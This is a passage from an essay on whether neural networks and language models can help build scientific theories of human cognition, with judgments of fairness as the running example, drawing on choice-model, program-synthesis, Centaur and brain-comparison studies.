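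On this view, a network that predicts verdicts about fairness could be an early stage of a theory. But Norvig doubts that a simple theory can explain every subject. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) quotes him as believing that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model".

### Whether language models end the mystery

Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, thinks language models have already changed what science can hope to explain. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026), he uses "mysterianism" to mean near-total bewilderment about how the mind's most important abilities work. He uses the word more loosely than McGinn, who thinks human minds can never explain consciousness. Sripada says most scientists have been bewildered in this way while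 being quite sure that the brain is a machine.

His first example is Chomsky, who thought that nobody understood how people find new and fitting things to say, and that science might never explain it. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones on your way to class, you would have plenty to say, but no short list of rules seems able to produce your remarks. His second is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was just as pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, because what a person concludes may depend on anything else she knows. Judging fairness is like this too, since almost any fact, such as who missed lunch, can matter.

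Language models now converse and reason about almost any subject, so at least one mechanism can do these things. Sripada admits that "building is not understanding", but says that a working system gives researchers a starting point for understanding, because they can inspect it, retrain it, damage it and compare it with others. He also thinks models and people probably share some principles of thought, a view he discusses in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). If they do, explaining the models would explain much about people.

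The obvious objection to learning concepts from data is that it replaces one opaque system with another. Engineers did not need a theory of conversation to build a language model, so their success doesn't show that they understand conversation. Geiger and colleagues give the objection some support. They imagine scientists who can record and alter everything in a living brain, and note that many philosophers and psychologists have thought these scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers already have nearly this much access to artificial networks.

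The objection is fairly accurate about most of these abilities today, but it gives no reason to think that the networks will stay opaque. Researchers have already used their access to the networks to find the slot and router that some models use to separate belief from reality, a mechanism nobody designed. This work has begun to explain how models handle belief, at least in short stories about coloured cups. There is nothing comparable for fairness yet, and an explanation of how a network judges fairness would apply to people only if Sripada is right about the shared principles.

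In *Metaphysical flux*, the columnist Ross Douthat predicts the opposite, that AI will leave many people more "mysterian". But he is writing about consciousness, which could seem more puzzling than ever even if scientists learned how people judge what is fair.

### Getting a theory out of a network

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) was an early attempt to turn a learned model into a theory. Its data came from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players in more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. The study used the roughly 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other.

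They began with a simple choice model. It gives each type of character, such as a man, a girl or a dog, a utility u, and adds up the value of each side of the road:

v = Σ uᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

The first sum covers the characters on that side. In the second, fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to that side and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. The probability that a player spares the left side is then

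P(left) = e^(v_left)/(e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

The researchers fitted the utilities and weights to 80% of the decisions and tested the model on the rest. They tried several versions of the model, then trained a neural network on the same decisions to see how much the predictions could improve.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 57.1 |
| All people count the same, and all animals count the same | 63.0 |
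| Each type of character has its own utility | 73.2 |
| As above, plus principles about swerving and crossing illegally | 76.3 |
| Neural network | 77.4 |

The researchers used the network's accuracy as the target for their choice models. They looked for dilemmas that the network predicted well and the best choice model predicted badly, and sorted them into groups by hand. In one dilemma, a car must either stay on course and hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, or swerve and hit a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of players spared the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 41%.

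An example with made-up weights shows what went wrong. The woman's utility is 1 and the cat's is 0.2, and the model subtracts 0.8 from the woman's side for crossing illegally and 0.4 for making the car swerve. Her side is then worth −0.2, and the model gives her a 40% chance of being spared. Players evidently don't add things up like this when choosing between a person and an animal. If the model includes a feature for such choices that adds 1.6 to the human side, her chance rises to 77%.

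Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when the two sides differed mainly in age. Players spared children much more often than the choice model predicted, and cared less about who was crossing legally. The researchers added six features, which marked dilemmas about humans and animals, old and young, more and fewer lives, fitness, sex and social status. Accuracy rose to 77.1%, which closed about three quarters of the remaining gap. The gain was small overall, but on some dilemmas the earlier model had predicted the opposite of what most people chose. The remaining errors suggested further features to add, such as whether all the humans were criminals, which made people less keen to save them over animals.

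The researchers wrote these features by hand, as the designer of the first complaint program did, but only after a network had learned to predict the decisions. Features written before training limit what the program can learn, while features written afterwards are a hypothesis about what the network has learned, which fails if adding them does not improve the predictions. When the team gave the six features to the network as well, its predictions improved with small amounts of data but not with large amounts. This suggests that, given enough data, the network had formed something equivalent on its own.

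Part of the credit still belongs to people. The game's designers had used the six features as categories to create the dilemmas, so the researchers already had names for what they found. People had also defined the network's 42 inputs, which listed the characters on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal, so the network never had to discover that pregnancy or traffic law might matter. A network that learned about fairness from ordinary text would have no such list, and its errors would be much harder to sort into groups.

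As Chomsky might also point out, a weight for preferring people to animals records the preference without explaining it. But the study did show something about how considerations combine. The preference for people largely overrides the objection to crossing illegally, whereas the original choice model weighed the two against each other.

### Programs that reproduce people's mistakes

A choice model describes what a large group tends to do. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to explain individual answers to a well-known set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

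To study each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They showed this program and the wrong answer to a language model, which proposed changes to a few lines. They then ran every altered program and kept only those that produced exactly the grid the person had drawn. The language model is opaque, but this does not affect the result, because its proposals are only guesses and anyone can read and run the programs they kept.

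The method found programs that reproduced about 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. On puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs for wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself accounts for some of this difference, but it shortened the programs for correct answers by only 5%. People therefore seem to settle for rules that are too simple. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. One person apparently picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which worked for the first two examples but failed on the third.

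The method also reproduced about half of the errors made by several reasoning models, and these errors showed the same tendencies. The amount of reasoning a model did helped predict how much it simplified.

A program comes closer to an explanation than a list of weights does, because it specifies what the person did with the grid. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how they arrived at the rule. Often more than one program reproduces the same answer, and about half of the errors remain unexplained. The method also depends on a programming language designed for these puzzles and on hand-written solutions to 400 of them. Fairness has no agreed solution to start from, but researchers could perhaps begin with a program that weighs work, need and promises, and see which lines they had to change to reproduce each person's verdicts.

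### One model for many experiments

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on the results of psychology experiments. They published it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which argues that psychology has too many theories that each cover a single ability. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or explore.

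Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that it outperformed every model researchers had built for a particular task, and that its makers first called it a unified model of human cognition but later toned down that claim. Orr and colleagues think it is moving towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition", which would predict what people do without describing the thinking behind it.

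*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that a system that thinks and one that does not can get the same score if researchers compare only outputs. The paper accuses Centaur's makers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. But as philosophers normally use the term, it does not imply that matching outputs is enough for having a mind, because two systems can produce the same outputs by working in different ways. The paper's stronger objection is that nobody has shown that Centaur works the way people do.

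These criticisms are reasons not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, but it could still help someone looking for one. Agrawal and colleagues' network was not a theory either, but they used it to find which dilemmas their own theory got wrong. Centaur could be used in the same way for far more kinds of behaviour.

### Whether networks organise meaning as people do

If networks and people organise meaning in similar ways, a theory of one is more likely to apply to the other. Some evidence that they do comes from how models represent what could happen. For example, chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday makes no sense.

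Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions inside language models. They derived a direction for each distinction from pairs of sentences that differed in it, much as Yu and colleagues did for fairness, and tested the directions on sentences from other studies. In models with 2 billion or more parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the whole sentence.

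The directions also tracked how much people disagree. The researchers used three of them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table gives some of their examples in percentages, with predictions based on Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from the sentence's probability |
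|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |

The models learned to tell nonsense from everything else first, and the improbable from the impossible last. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (*Shades of Zero*, 2025) had found that a model's output probabilities also separate the improbable from the impossible late in training. Young children have trouble with this distinction too.

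Lepori and colleagues also used the models to form a new hypothesis about people. The direction that separates impossible events from nonsense was related to how easily people could imagine a sentence. People may therefore use imagination to tell the two apart, which psychologists could test. The evidence that the directions affect what the models write is still preliminary, but the same method could show whether a model places disputed divisions of a cake between clearly fair and clearly unfair ones, and whether their position predicts how people's opinions split.

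Evidence from brain scans is less favourable. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words to describe different events, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Who did what to whom matters a great deal for fairness, since "she cheated him" and "he cheated her" differ in who has grounds for complaint.

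For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's activity was, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlations were positive across all pairs, but for the 918 pairs that shared many words, transformers averaged −0.045 in the brain's language areas. A method that averages codes for the words and ignores their order scored −0.204. The best result, 0.070, came from a hybrid that stores a separate code for each role, such as the person acting. Transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain did.

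Fodor and colleagues stress that their study does not show that language models confuse the cameraman with the director. Their hybrid relies on GPT-4 to identify the roles. They had 502 people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. On the same 918 pairs, these ratings had a correlation of about 0.66 with the transformers' activity and 0.84 with the ratings GPT-4 gave when asked directly. Yet the human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain scans. If people's judgements of meaning do not match the scans, a model's failure to match the scans is weak evidence that it organises meaning differently from people.

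Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found something similar without brain data, in four fairly small models trained only to predict text. In their first experiment, the models' overall activity for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event. But some attention heads reliably encoded who had acted on whom. Comparing overall activity can therefore miss important information carried by a small part of the model, such as the few directions that carried it in the stories about coloured cups.

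Another comparison with the brain was more favourable to the models. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with recordings of electrical brain activity from 25 people who were completing abstract patterns. It reports moderate positive correlations, but the average was only 0.21, and no model's correlation was clearly distinguishable from chance. Neither brain study settles whether models and people organise meaning in the same way.

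### What would count as an account of fairness

Geiger and colleagues offer a standard for when a simple theory explains a complicated system. Let L be the system, such as a network, and H the theory. For every relevant change i to the network, there should be a matching change ω(i) to the theory, such that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run gives the result of applying the network or the theory to a case, and τ translates the network's state into the theory's terms. So changing the network and translating the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the theory. This is a stricter test than predicting what the unchanged network will do.

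Suppose a theory of fairness holds that a person deserves a share equal to

a × (her share of the work) + (1 − a) × (an equal share)

where a is how much the person judging cares about work. Ann and her brother bake a cake. She does 80% of the work and gets 60% of the cake. If a is 0.5, she deserves 65%, so she has slightly too little. Now suppose researchers find the part of a network that records who did the work, and change Ann's share from 80% to 20% while leaving the story as it is. According to the theory, she now deserves 35% and has far too much. If the theory describes the network, the network should stop predicting a complaint from Ann and start predicting one from her brother.

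This theory would soon fail, for example when the brother had missed lunch. Researchers could then add a term for need, much as Agrawal and colleagues added features to their choice model. They would have to test each new term by changing the network as well as measuring accuracy, since a theory can match a network's answers and still be wrong about how the network produces them. No published account of fairness seems to meet this standard yet.

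An account of the human concept would need further evidence, because researchers cannot change a person's idea of who did the work by adjusting her brain. They could instead run the proposed experiment on people's stable differences of view, to test whether a single value of the parameter *a* for each person predicts her judgments as the facts change. If it did, the theory would explain some of people's disagreements as well as their agreement.

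Such a theory could be useful without covering every case. Norvig points out that the ideal gas law ignores the movements of individual molecules and is not exactly true, but it gives good predictions and insight. Similarly, a few considerations such as work, need and promises might explain most verdicts about fairness. Researchers could test this by adding considerations one at a time and measuring the gap in accuracy between the theory and the best network. If the gap stayed large however many they added, fairness could still be studied, but it might have no short theory.
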